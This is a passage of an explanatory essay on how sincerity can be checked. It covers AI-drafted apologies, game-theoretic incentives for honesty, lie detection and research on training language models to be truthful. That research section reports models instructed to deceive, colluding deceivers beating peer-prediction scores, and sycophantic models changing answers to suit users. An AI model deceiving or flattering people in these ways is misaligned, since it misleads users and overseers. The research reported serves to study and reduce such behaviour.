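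So a company can stand behind the truth of what its chatbot says and keep the chatbot's promises, because it can make both good with money. It can't supply sincerity with money. Nobody at Air Canada believed what the chatbot told Moffatt about the discount, and nobody was lying to him either. If the chatbot had also said it was sorry for his loss, the airline couldn't have compensated him for the fact that nobody was sorry.

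### Messages that a machine drafts and a person sends

The case is different when a person adopts the machine's words as her own. Suppose Ana asks a model to write her email, reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it. Her promise binds her as if she had written it herself, just as a contract binds a client whose lawyer wrote it. She may also be as sorry as the email says. But Ben has lost one piece of evidence, because he can no longer infer from the wording that she spent any time thinking about what she had done.

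In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed their own students about the shooting and urged them to look after one another. The email ended with a note that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. The *Vanderbilt Hustler*, the student newspaper, reported an angry reaction, including from a student who thought the senders could not be bothered to reflect for themselves. An associate dean who had signed the email apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment, and she and a colleague stepped back from their duties while the college reviewed the incident. The administrators had put their names to the message and been honest about its source, so by Moran's standards there were people answering for it, but the students wanted more than that.

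Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei (2023) tested a milder version of this situation with 208 adults. Each participant imagined a long-standing friend called Taylor, wrote to Taylor about being burnt out, quarrelling with a colleague or having a birthday coming up, and then read a description of Taylor's thoughtful reply. They learned that Taylor had revised the reply alone, with help from an AI system, or with help from a member of an online writing community. Those who learned about the AI thought Taylor had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. Those who learned about the human helper reacted just as badly. Participants seem to have minded that Taylor had help, whether it came from an AI or a person.

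Participants in that experiment never read the reply itself, but Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people real replies in nine studies with 6,282 participants. The participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received sympathetic responses, all written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the response and others that an AI had. Those who thought a human was replying rated the response as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The wording can't explain this gap, since only the label differed. The gap came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care, and less from those that only showed understanding.

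Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher (2023) found a similar effect in apologies between colleagues who work in different languages. Readers who knew that the sender had used an AI tool considered the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive.

These results fit the assurance view only in part. They support Moran's claim that people want more from an apology than accurate information, and a label saying that no human was involved removes what he thinks matters most, a person who addresses them. But Taylor addressed the reply to a friend and took responsibility for it, and participants still rated it lower. The simplest explanation is that they also treat effort as evidence of caring, which the assurance view says they should not need. The evidence is limited, because imagining a friend is not the same as having one, and a single exchange with a stranger in a study involves little to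 forgive.

Ben would probably not know whether Ana had used a model. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) found that people could not distinguish machine-written profiles on dating, professional and home-rental sites from human-written ones. Participants in Rubin's studies who suspected, without prompting, that their human correspondent had used AI also rated the response lower. Ana could therefore write a sincere apology herself and still get less credit for it because Ben has read about people who use AI to write theirs and suspects that she did too.

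## The view that incentives can make people say what they believe

If Ben can rely on Ana's word only when she is sincere, he could try to arrange things so that she loses by being insincere. Economists have worked on this idea since the 1970s. They compare what a speaker gains and loses by each thing she might say, and look for arrangements under which she does best by saying what she believes. Ben would not have to read Ana's face or trust her character, and her knowing exactly how the arrangement worked would not undermine it.

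### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests agree.

Suppose Ana knows how many days she needs to raise the money, while Ben knows only that the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Ben will set a deadline and wants it to match the number of days she needs. Ana wants 10 extra days as a cushion, but no more, because he charges interest until the deadline. If Ben believed any exact figure she gave him, she would overstate her need by 10 days. If he expected this and subtracted 10, she would overstate it by 20.

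A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose Ana says only whether she needs more or less than 30 days, and Ben sets the deadline in the middle of the range she names, at 65 or 15 days. If she needs 20 days, she wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she gains nothing by claiming to need longer. If she needs exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from both. She therefore tells the truth, but Ben learns only whether she needs more or less than 30 days.

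Crawford and Sobel proved that, under their assumptions, honest communication always takes this form, with the sender in effect reporting only which of several ranges contains the truth. Ana's case allows at most two ranges. If she wanted only one extra day, there could be up to seven. If she wanted 25 or more, the only range would be 0 to 100, and Ben would learn nothing from her report.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but when one's gain is the other's loss, messages are no more informative than babbling, which is unrelated to what the sender knows. Ana has no reason to lie about which café she is waiting in if she and Ben both want to have lunch together. But she wants Ben to stop calling whether or not she intends to pay, so she will write whatever makes him stop. Davidson reached the same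 conclusion about signs of sincerity without using mathematics.

Lying usually carries some penalty for the speaker. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik describes cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end is information that people can withhold but not fake, such as a bank balance that Ana may show Ben or keep to herself. In between, people can lie but face a penalty, such as a fine or a bad conscience. Kartik's model predicts that speakers in this position will exaggerate, that hearers will allow for it, and that the strongest claims will come from people in different situations who all say the same thing.

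### Signals that a liar would not pay for

Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a cost can make a signal informative. In his best-known example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which are which. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so the education raises a worker's pay by 1. Each year of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker half that. If employers require a year and a half, the more productive workers enrol because it costs them only 0.75, and the less productive ones don't because it would cost them 1.5. The diploma then identifies the more productive workers, even if they learned nothing at college.

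Biologists have a similar theory. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because it is a burden. Many colleagues were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which such signals are stable, provided that the same tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom added in 2001 that honest signallers may bear very little burden, as long as cheating would harm them substantially.

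Ana can use this by leaving a deposit of 200 euros with a neighbour, who will give it to Ben if she doesn't repay him by Friday. Being believed is worth 100 euros to her.

- If she means to repay, she loses the deposit only if something like a frozen bank account prevents her. She puts the chance of that at 0.05, so her expected cost is 0.05 × 200 = 10 euros.
- If she doesn't mean to repay, she loses it unless something like her brother's intervention makes her pay after all. She puts the chance of losing it at 0.9, so her expected cost is 0.9 × 200 = 180 euros.

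A sincere Ana posts the deposit because she expects to lose only 10 euros and gain 100, while an insincere Ana does not because she expects to lose 180. Ben can therefore tell whether she is sincere by whether she posts it. In general, the signal works if the expected cost is below the value of being believed for a sincere speaker and above it for an insincere one. Here any deposit between about 112 and 2,000 euros would work. With a deposit of 100 euros, an insincere Ana would expect to lose only 90, so she would post it too.

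In the earlier example of a hundred debtors, the liars copied the sign of sincerity as soon as they noticed that it worked. Liars who notice that deposits work still won't post one if it costs them more than they would gain. Deposits therefore do better on the fourth mark of verification, that a check should work even when a faker knows how it works. But their success depends on how much Ana would gain by lying and how much she can afford, and Ben has to guess both. If leaving town with his money is worth 300 euros to her, she will post a 200-euro deposit and still leave on Thursday. If she is honest but doesn't have 200 euros, which is likely enough for someone who is late with a debt, she will look like a liar.

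Even with the right numbers, the deposit shows what Ana expects to happen, which is not quite the same as what she intends. Suppose she doesn't intend to pay but knows that her brother has found out and will certainly make her. She would post the deposit as readily as a sincere debtor, because she expects to get it back. The deposit could also change her mind if she posted it while undecided, since the risk of losing 200 euros would give her a new reason to pay. Ben would then be more likely to get his money, but he wouldn't learn what she meant on Monday.

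### Scoring a forecast

Ben might want to know how confident Ana is as well as whether she intends to pay. Meteorologists had a similar problem with forecasters who gave probabilities of rain, since one wet afternoon doesn't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

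Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Her report can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. Such a rule is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Another strictly proper rule penalizes her by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70%, her actual belief, and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

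The guarantee holds for someone who cares only about her average score, but Ana also cares about other things. Suppose Ben multiplies the Brier penalty by 200 euros, and each percentage point of confidence she gives him is worth 1 euro to her. Overstating her chance of paying by 10 points then costs her 2 euros on average and brings in 10. Her best choice is to overstate it by 25 points, which costs 12.50 and brings in 25. Ben could learn to subtract 25 from her figure, but anyone in her position who believes her chance is 75% or more will report 100%, and he can't tell these people apart. Kartik's model predicts this pattern of exaggeration.

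Ana also has some control over whether she pays, whereas a forecaster has no control over the weather. If Ben rewarded her only for accuracy, she could say she will certainly not pay, keep the money and get a perfect score.

### The Bayesian truth serum

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but there will never be an outcome to compare with Ana's apology. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method of scoring surveys for questions that have no such outcome. He called it the Bayesian truth serum.

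Suppose a researcher asks a large number of late-paying debtors, "Are you sorry?" Each debtor answers yes or no and also predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. A debtor's score has two parts:

- Information score: log (share of people who gave her answer ÷ average prediction of that share). The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes the matching root.
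- Prediction score: for each possible answer, take log (her prediction ÷ actual share), multiply it by the actual share, and add up the results. This is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the debtors say yes and everyone had predicted 20%. Using natural logarithms, a debtor who said yes gets log (30 ÷ 20) = 0.405, and one who said no gets log (70 ÷ 80) = −0.134. Everyone's prediction score is 0.3 × log (20 ÷ 30) + 0.7 × log (80 ÷ 70) = −0.028. The totals are 0.377 for yes and −0.162 for no. When the two parts are weighted equally, the group's scores always add up to zero, so the debtors are competing with each other.

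This rewards honesty because people's own feelings are evidence about other people's. Suppose the debtors know that either 20% or 60% of them are sorry, and think both equally likely. A debtor who is sorry should think 60% more likely, because she is more likely to be sorry if many others are. Using Bayes' rule, she predicts 50% on average. A debtor who isn't sorry leans the other way and predicts 33%. So a debtor who is sorry expects yes to be more common than the debtors predict on average. If everyone else is honest, she expects an information score of 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. A debtor who isn't sorry expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Both expect a higher score for telling the truth, even though nobody will check their answers.

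Several assumptions make this work:

- The debtors start with the same view of how common regret might be, and update it correctly.
- Debtors who differ in what they feel also differ in what they expect of others.
- There are many of them.
- They want a high score more than anything they could gain by lying.
- Each of them believes that the others are answering honestly.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by being the only liar. But if every debtor gave the opposite of the true answer and expected the others to do the same, their scores would be the same as if everyone were honest, because only the words "yes" and "no" would be swapped.

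A high score also does not show that a particular debtor was sincere. In the example with 30%, a debtor who says yes gets 0.377 whether or not they are sorry. The method gives people a reason to answer honestly, but it does not identify which answers are honest.

### Scoring one answer by another

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a related method in 2005, which they named peer prediction. Each person gives only an answer, which the method turns into a forecast of what somebody else will say and scores with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a debtor's yes becomes a forecast of a 50% chance that another debtor will say yes, and a no becomes a forecast of 33%. A debtor who is sorry really does believe the chance is 50%, so under the Brier formula she expects a penalty of 0.25 if she is honest and 0.28 if she lies. A debtor who isn't sorry believes it is 33%, so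 she expects 0.22 if she is honest and 0.25 if she lies.

Unlike the truth serum, this method requires the researcher to know the debtors' starting beliefs so that she can convert their answers into forecasts. The debtors can also collude. If they all agree to say no, each is forecasting a 33% chance of an event that never happens, and each gets a penalty of only 0.11. They do better this way than by being honest, and nobody gains by answering differently. The truth serum gives such a group less to gain, because if everyone says no and everyone predicted it, every score is zero.

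### A survey of psychologists

The best-known use of the truth serum is a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices. About 36% responded, anonymously. The researchers told one group that they would give money to a charity of each respondent's choice, and that the amount would depend on how truthful her answers were according to a published scoring method. They told a control group only that they would make a donation. These are the percentages who admitted to five of the practices:

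| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if predicted from the start | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4 | 66.5 |

Only two of the ten differences, those for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a surprising result, passed the strict statistical threshold appropriate for that many comparisons. The difference for falsifying data is proportionally large but rests on very few people. The incentive generally had more effect on admissions of practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if it overcame a reluctance to confess. This pattern was weaker when the researchers left out falsification.

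The survey supports the claim that people admit to more when honesty has consequences. It is weaker evidence for Prelec's formula, because respondents never saw it. They got a link to the article and an assurance that the method rewarded truth. Someone who believed that lying would take money from a children's charity might have confessed under any scoring rule. John and her colleagues also had no independent record of what the psychologists had done, so they could only infer that the higher figures were closer to the truth. That inference is reasonable, since few people falsely confess to fraud, but the survey still lacks the third mark, a test against known cases.

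### Truth serum for language models

Researchers who train language models have taken up these methods because models increasingly answer questions that their trainers can't check. A model has no use for money, but a truth serum can score its answers during training. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to give models an incentive to answer truthfully. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable model B's answer is before and after reading model A's. Model A scores the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If the expert finds B's answer four times as probable after reading A's, A scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The expert doesn't need to know the right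 answer.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million weights, so it could hardly have marked the answers itself. When the researchers instead used models as ordinary judges of quality, even one with 7 billion weights gave worse results.

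Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could expose a deceiver. They ran two copies of a model, told one to answer honestly and the other to deceive, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Unlike John and her colleagues, they knew which answers were honest, because they had given the instructions. The honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance. Small experts often did surprisingly well against large models. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more.

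The method performed worst in subjects where answers are hardest to check. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.80 across mathematical subjects but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with less accurate answers. The mathematical guarantee covers only a single deceiver among honest participants, as with the debtors. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-weight expert, deceivers scored higher than honest models when there were at least two deceivers, although honest models did better against them when the expert was much smaller.

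Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's own formula to train a small model to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to change its answers to suit the user. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times after the user had expressed an opinion, and predicted each time what percentage of people would say "true". The 64 answers took the place of the debtors. Before training, the user's stating an opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions, and afterwards on 4%. The model's accuracy when the user had stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

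These are good results for a method that doesn't use correct answers, but Prelec's theory may not explain them. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the predictions, not the answers, sycophancy fell nearly as much, and they don't know why. They trained each version only once, and the method made little difference to three of the four other models they tested on the same questions. The scoring also has the same problem as with the debtors, that a model that always inverted its beliefs would score as well as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues think training avoids this because the model starts out mostly truthful.

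The experiment also doesn't show that the trained model is sincere. The model has become more consistent, since it no longer changes its answer to please the user. It may be reporting what it believes, or it may have learned to ignore a certain kind of sentence in the prompt. The experiment measured only the model's answers, which would be the same either way.

### What the stakes can reach

An incentive has to depend on something that can be checked. Ben can make Ana's deposit depend on whether she pays, but not on whether she is sorry. He could ask her to give something up as part of her apology. In experiments that Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe published in 2009, people judged apologies more sincere when the person apologising had made a sacrifice. But a sacrifice shows that someone is sorry only if people who aren't sorry would be unwilling to make it, and someone who wants to keep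 a useful friend may buy flowers without being sorry. The son who visited his parents every Sunday to inherit their house gave up a lot of time, which they mistook for a sign of love, because the house was worth more to him than his Sundays.

The truth serum can be applied to feelings, but it works best in anonymous surveys, where respondents have little to gain by impressing anyone. A researcher could use it to estimate how many mourners at funerals are grieving. If a widow's family could see her answer, a small payment for honesty would do little to overcome her wish not to shock them, but if they couldn't see it, they would learn nothing about her. And if she is mistaken about her own grief, the payment can at most lead her to report her mistaken belief honestly.

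An incentive can also weaken evidence of love. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as love and guilt are useful to people partly because they persist when they conflict with self-interest. A wife who wants to know whether her husband loves her could have him sign a contract under which he loses everything if he leaves. She could then be fairly confident that he would stay, but his staying would be weaker evidence of love than it was before he signed.

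## The view that sincerity is a physical state that can be read

Signs, conduct and deposits give Ben only indirect evidence of whether Ana intends to repay him. On the physical view, her intention is a state of her brain, so an instrument could in principle detect it, though Ben has no such instrument. It would work like a thermometer. Parents can judge a fever by feeling a child's forehead and asking how she is, but a thermometer gives the same reading whether or not she wants to stay home from school.

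### The argument from physicalism

Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including her mind, is physical. Applied to Ana, a common argument for it goes like this:

1. Ana's intention to repay Ben affects what she does. Because of it, she takes an extra shift on Tuesday and opens her bank's website on Thursday.
2. Her arms and legs move because her brain sends signals along nerves to her muscles. Physiologists have found no movement that needs a cause from outside the physical world.
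3. So if her intention moves her, it must itself be a physical state, presumably of her brain.
4. If she had been planning to leave town instead, that state would have been different.
5. A good enough instrument could detect the difference.

If the argument is right, it solves a problem that defeated the conduct view. The son who visited his parents every Sunday for the sake of their house behaved exactly like a loving son, but his brain would have differed from a loving son's. The argument also avoids Davidson's objection to signs of sincerity, because a brain state is not a conventional sign that liars can learn to use.

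A dualist, who believes the mind is not physical, will reject the third step but can still accept that intentions leave regular traces in the brain. A reliable trace would be enough for Ben.

The fifth step is more doubtful than it looks. Two phones can store the same seven o'clock alarm as different patterns in different parts of their memory, so an engineer who had learned to find it in one phone would have to start again with the other. Ana's brain and Ben's have different histories, so an instrument might also have to learn each person's patterns separately. And when Ana is asleep on Wednesday, she still intends to pay on Friday, so her intention may depend on how her brain cells are connected. No scanner can map those connections in a living person.

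These are engineering difficulties, and they don't refute the claim that sincerity can be read in principle. But that claim doesn't show that any existing instrument works. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review, treats the two questions separately. It says that measuring brain activity had good potential in theory, but that nobody knew enough to tell whether it would ever detect deception in real time.

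### What people can tell by looking and listening

Most people have to judge sincerity without instruments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or special aids, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the honest statements, so they tended to believe what they heard.

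The average of those two percentages is called balanced accuracy. It is useful because someone who judges every statement honest will be right about all the honest statements and wrong about all the lies, and so will score 50%, the same as someone who tosses a coin.

People who scored well above 54% did not necessarily have a talent for detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than guessing could produce. If 1,000 people each judged 20 statements by tossing a coin, about 21 of them would get at least 15 right. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

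Hearers might do badly because they look for the wrong things, or because liars give them little to notice. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. Later work suggests that the best combination of the available cues would raise accuracy to about 68%. So hearers could probably do better than 54%, but not well enough for Ben to rely on them.

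Researchers know the error rate of unaided judgment quite well, because in experiments they can find out or decide who lies. Unaided judgment does much worse on the other criteria for verification. Two people who watch the same speaker often disagree about whether the speaker is sincere, and a liar who knows that listeners distrust hesitation can rehearse to avoid it.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in heart rate, while someone answers questions. In the comparison question test, the examiner asks some questions about the matter under investigation and some vaguer ones that would make most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever betrayed a friend. Examiners expect liars to react more strongly to the questions about the matter under investigation, and honest people to the vaguer ones.

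The main weakness of the test is that things other than lying can cause these reactions. Truthful people may also fear that the examiner will not believe them. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others think they are guilty. If Ana knew that Ben had already made up his mind about her, her heart might race when the examiner asked about Friday, even if she was sincere.

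The committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. In controlled experiments, the median accuracy index was 0.86. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar has a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in beating them.

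It also thought the studies almost certainly overstated how well the polygraph works in practice. Most experiments used mock crimes, where a liar has little to lose. In real investigations, researchers seldom know independently who lied, and some rely on confessions that the test helped to produce. Suppose 100 liars take the test and 60 fail. The police question those 60, and 30 confess. Nobody questions the 40 who passed, so none of them confesses. A study that counts only confessed liars will find that the polygraph caught 30 out of 30, although it missed 40 of the original 100.

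Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reports that proponents claim an accuracy of 90% or better. In 2021 Honts and two colleagues combined 138 sets of results and found an effect size of 0.69, which summarises how closely the test's outcomes matched the truth. They also found that the test did better when people were more motivated. This is evidence against the worry that mock crimes make the polygraph look more accurate than it is, although one of the three works for Converus, a company that sells lie detection. Combining more studies also doesn't remove a bias that many of them share.

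A speaker in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a seminar at a British security research centre, argued that the polygraph's accuracy depends entirely on the kind of test. One kind tests for recognition instead of lying. An examiner might show a murder suspect pictures of six knives, including the murder weapon, and see whether he reacts to it. Anxiety is less of a problem with this test, since an innocent suspect has no reason to react to one knife more than the others. Ben can't use it, because Ana's regret is not a detail that only a guilty person would recognise.

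People who know how the polygraph works can also deliberately alter everything it measures, and the committee found enough evidence to worry that they could learn to beat the test this way. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph examiner than to an interrogator using a fake polygraph that they think is real. So the polygraph may be useful because people fear it, but they would have less reason to fear it if they knew the research.

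### Scanning the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects small changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers compare scans of people lying with scans of people telling the truth. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes the usual assumption that the truth comes to mind naturally and a liar has to suppress it. This is plausible for a surprise question, but less so for a swindler who has told the same story for years, or for Ana if she rehearsed her promise all weekend.

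Some studies support the physical view more directly because they separate the intention to deceive from saying something false. A person can deceive with a true statement if she expects the hearer not to believe it. Suppose Ana knows that Ben distrusts her and truthfully tells him she is at the station so that he will look elsewhere. In Unnsteinsson's terms, her statement is sincere but not genuine. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* found that brain activity could reveal an intention to deceive even when the message was true.

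In *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which participants sent honest or deceptive messages to an opponent in a game. Several brain regions were more active when participants intended to deceive, whether the message was false or true. A physicalist would predict this kind of difference.

But one of these regions, the right temporoparietal junction, is also active when people think about what others believe. Ana would do that if she were honest and worried that Ben might not believe her, so activity there would not show that she meant to deceive him.

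Even when groups of scans differ, the measurements may also be too unreliable to classify one person. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average reliability of 0.397 for fMRI measurements taken during tasks, where 1 means that repeated scans of the same people agree perfectly. A bathroom scale with that reliability could still show that men are heavier than women on average, but it would be nearly useless for tracking one person's weight.

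According to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, imaging studies often claim to detect lies with at least 90% accuracy, but they test willing and fairly relaxed people under controlled conditions. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, found that nearly all independent researchers who published on the question thought the technology was not ready for criminal courts.

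### Why an American court excluded a brain scan

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. To convict him of fraud, they had to prove intent, but he said he had billed in good faith. He wanted the jury to hear about brain scans by Steven Laken, whose company, Cephos, sold lie detection by fMRI.

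Judge Jane Stranch describes the scans in her opinion for the appeals court, *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012). Laken scanned Semrau twice in one morning while he answered questions such as whether he had used a certain billing code to cheat the insurer. The result was "not deceptive" for the first scan, about the billing codes, and deceptive for the second, about separate charges for a medical test. Laken blamed the second result on fatigue, scanned him again two weeks later with shorter questions, and got "not deceptive".

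The trial judge excluded the scans, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on most of the others, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion. Stranch gave several reasons:

- Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. Laken cited accuracy rates of 86% to 97%, but conceded that one of his own studies had found 71%.
- Laken's studies had used people aged 18 to 50 and recent mock crimes. Semrau was 63, had billed the insurer years earlier, and faced prison.
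- The scans could show only that his answers were truthful overall. He could have lied in answer to an important question and still passed.
- He did not tell the prosecution about the test beforehand. He risked nothing, because he could have kept quiet about a bad result.

Laken also testified that in one study the method had recognised only 6% of honest people as honest. If that figure applied to Semrau, and the three scans were independent, an honest man would have passed at least two only about 1% of the time. So either the figure did not apply to him or his results were very unlikely even for an honest man. With a known error rate, the jury could have worked out how much weight to give the scans.

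Stranch also doubted whether anyone could test the method on real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Laken agreed that a scan shows at most what someone believes during the scan, not what they had in mind years earlier. If Ben had Ana scanned on Saturday, he would at best learn what she believed that day about Monday.

Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the ruling right "at least based on what we know now". The qualification is sensible because most of the court's reasons were about the method and scans used in this case. But the difficulty of knowing who is really lying would affect a better scanner too.

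### Looking for lies in text

Ben has only Ana's email, so a test that works on text would suit him best. Researchers build such a test by collecting statements they have labelled as honest or deceptive and converting each into numbers, such as the frequency of certain words. They then train a program to distinguish the two kinds and test it on new statements.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work, covering 289 reports and 6,136 classification models. The combined results of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets, showed an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), after adjustment to an equal mix of lies and honest statements.

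That is much better than unaided judgment and close to the roughly 70% that trained people achieve when they score statements by hand against a list of criteria. Because such different methods give similar results, Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling on accuracy of 70% to 75%, which they think current research practices are unlikely to raise.

More advanced software has helped little. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over simpler measures of language. Models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further on examples of lies, were 3.5 points more accurate than older statistical methods. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than those older methods, but researchers mostly asked them whether a statement was a lie without training them for the task. Only 12 of the reports in the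 analysis used large language models, and the review covers work up to the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with proper training.

The quality of the data made more difference. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be honest but couldn't check that each statement complied. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher in these reports. In another 26%, researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from the impressions of human judges, although people are bad at detecting lies.

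Some of the models may not have detected lies at all. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the honest ones came from TripAdvisor and the false ones from people paid to write them. A model could do well on these by detecting differences between the two groups of writers that have nothing to do with honesty.

Researchers tested only 23.96% of the models on an independent dataset, where accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on average. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, accuracy sometimes dropped to chance when researchers used a model in a new domain, such as using one trained on deceptive opinions to judge deceptive intentions. Ana's promise expresses an intention, so Ben should be wary of a program trained on hotel reviews.

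The average could also be too high because researchers are more likely to publish good results, a bias that Loconte and colleagues could not test for. Because it is an average and not an upper limit, the similarity between methods doesn't prove that nobody can do better. The methods may have similar scores because their data have the same weaknesses.

Text analysis is easier to repeat than any other kind of lie detection, because two people who run the same program on the same email get the same result. This also helps a liar who has a copy of the program. Ana could rewrite her email until it passed, or ask a language model to do it for her.

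### When most statements are honest

Even if 74.4% were exactly right for emails like Ana's, Ben could easily misunderstand what it means. Suppose a company checks 1,000 statements from its customers, of which 50 are lies, with a test that is right 74.4% of the time on lies and honest statements alike. It catches about 37 of the lies, but it also flags about 243 of the 950 honest statements:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
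|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Honest statements | 243 | 707 | 950 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 280 flagged statements, or about 13%, are lies. The test still provides information, because a flag raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 5% to 13%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%. But a company that accused every customer it flagged would be wrong 87% of the time. For even half of the flagged statements to be lies, the test would have to be right 95% of the time. Running the test again wouldn't help, since the program would make the same mistakes.

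The share of lies matters as much as the accuracy of the test. In the earlier example, 20 of the hundred debtors were lying. The same test would flag about 15 of the liars and 20 of the sincere debtors, so a flagged debtor would still be more likely to be sincere than lying.

People usually decide whom to suspect without a program, and their suspicions are even less reliable. If the judges in Bond and DePaulo's data read the company's 1,000 statements and performed as they did in the experiments, only 6% of the statements they doubted would be lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines those data and questions the usual practice of testing people on equal numbers of lies and honest statements. Because the judges do better on honest statements and so few of the company's are lies, they would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed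 every customer would be right 95% of the time.

The National Research Council did a similar calculation for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. A test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Relaxing it so that only 39 loyal employees failed would let 8 of the spies pass. Doctors handle the same problem by following a screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

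### Reading the words someone imagines

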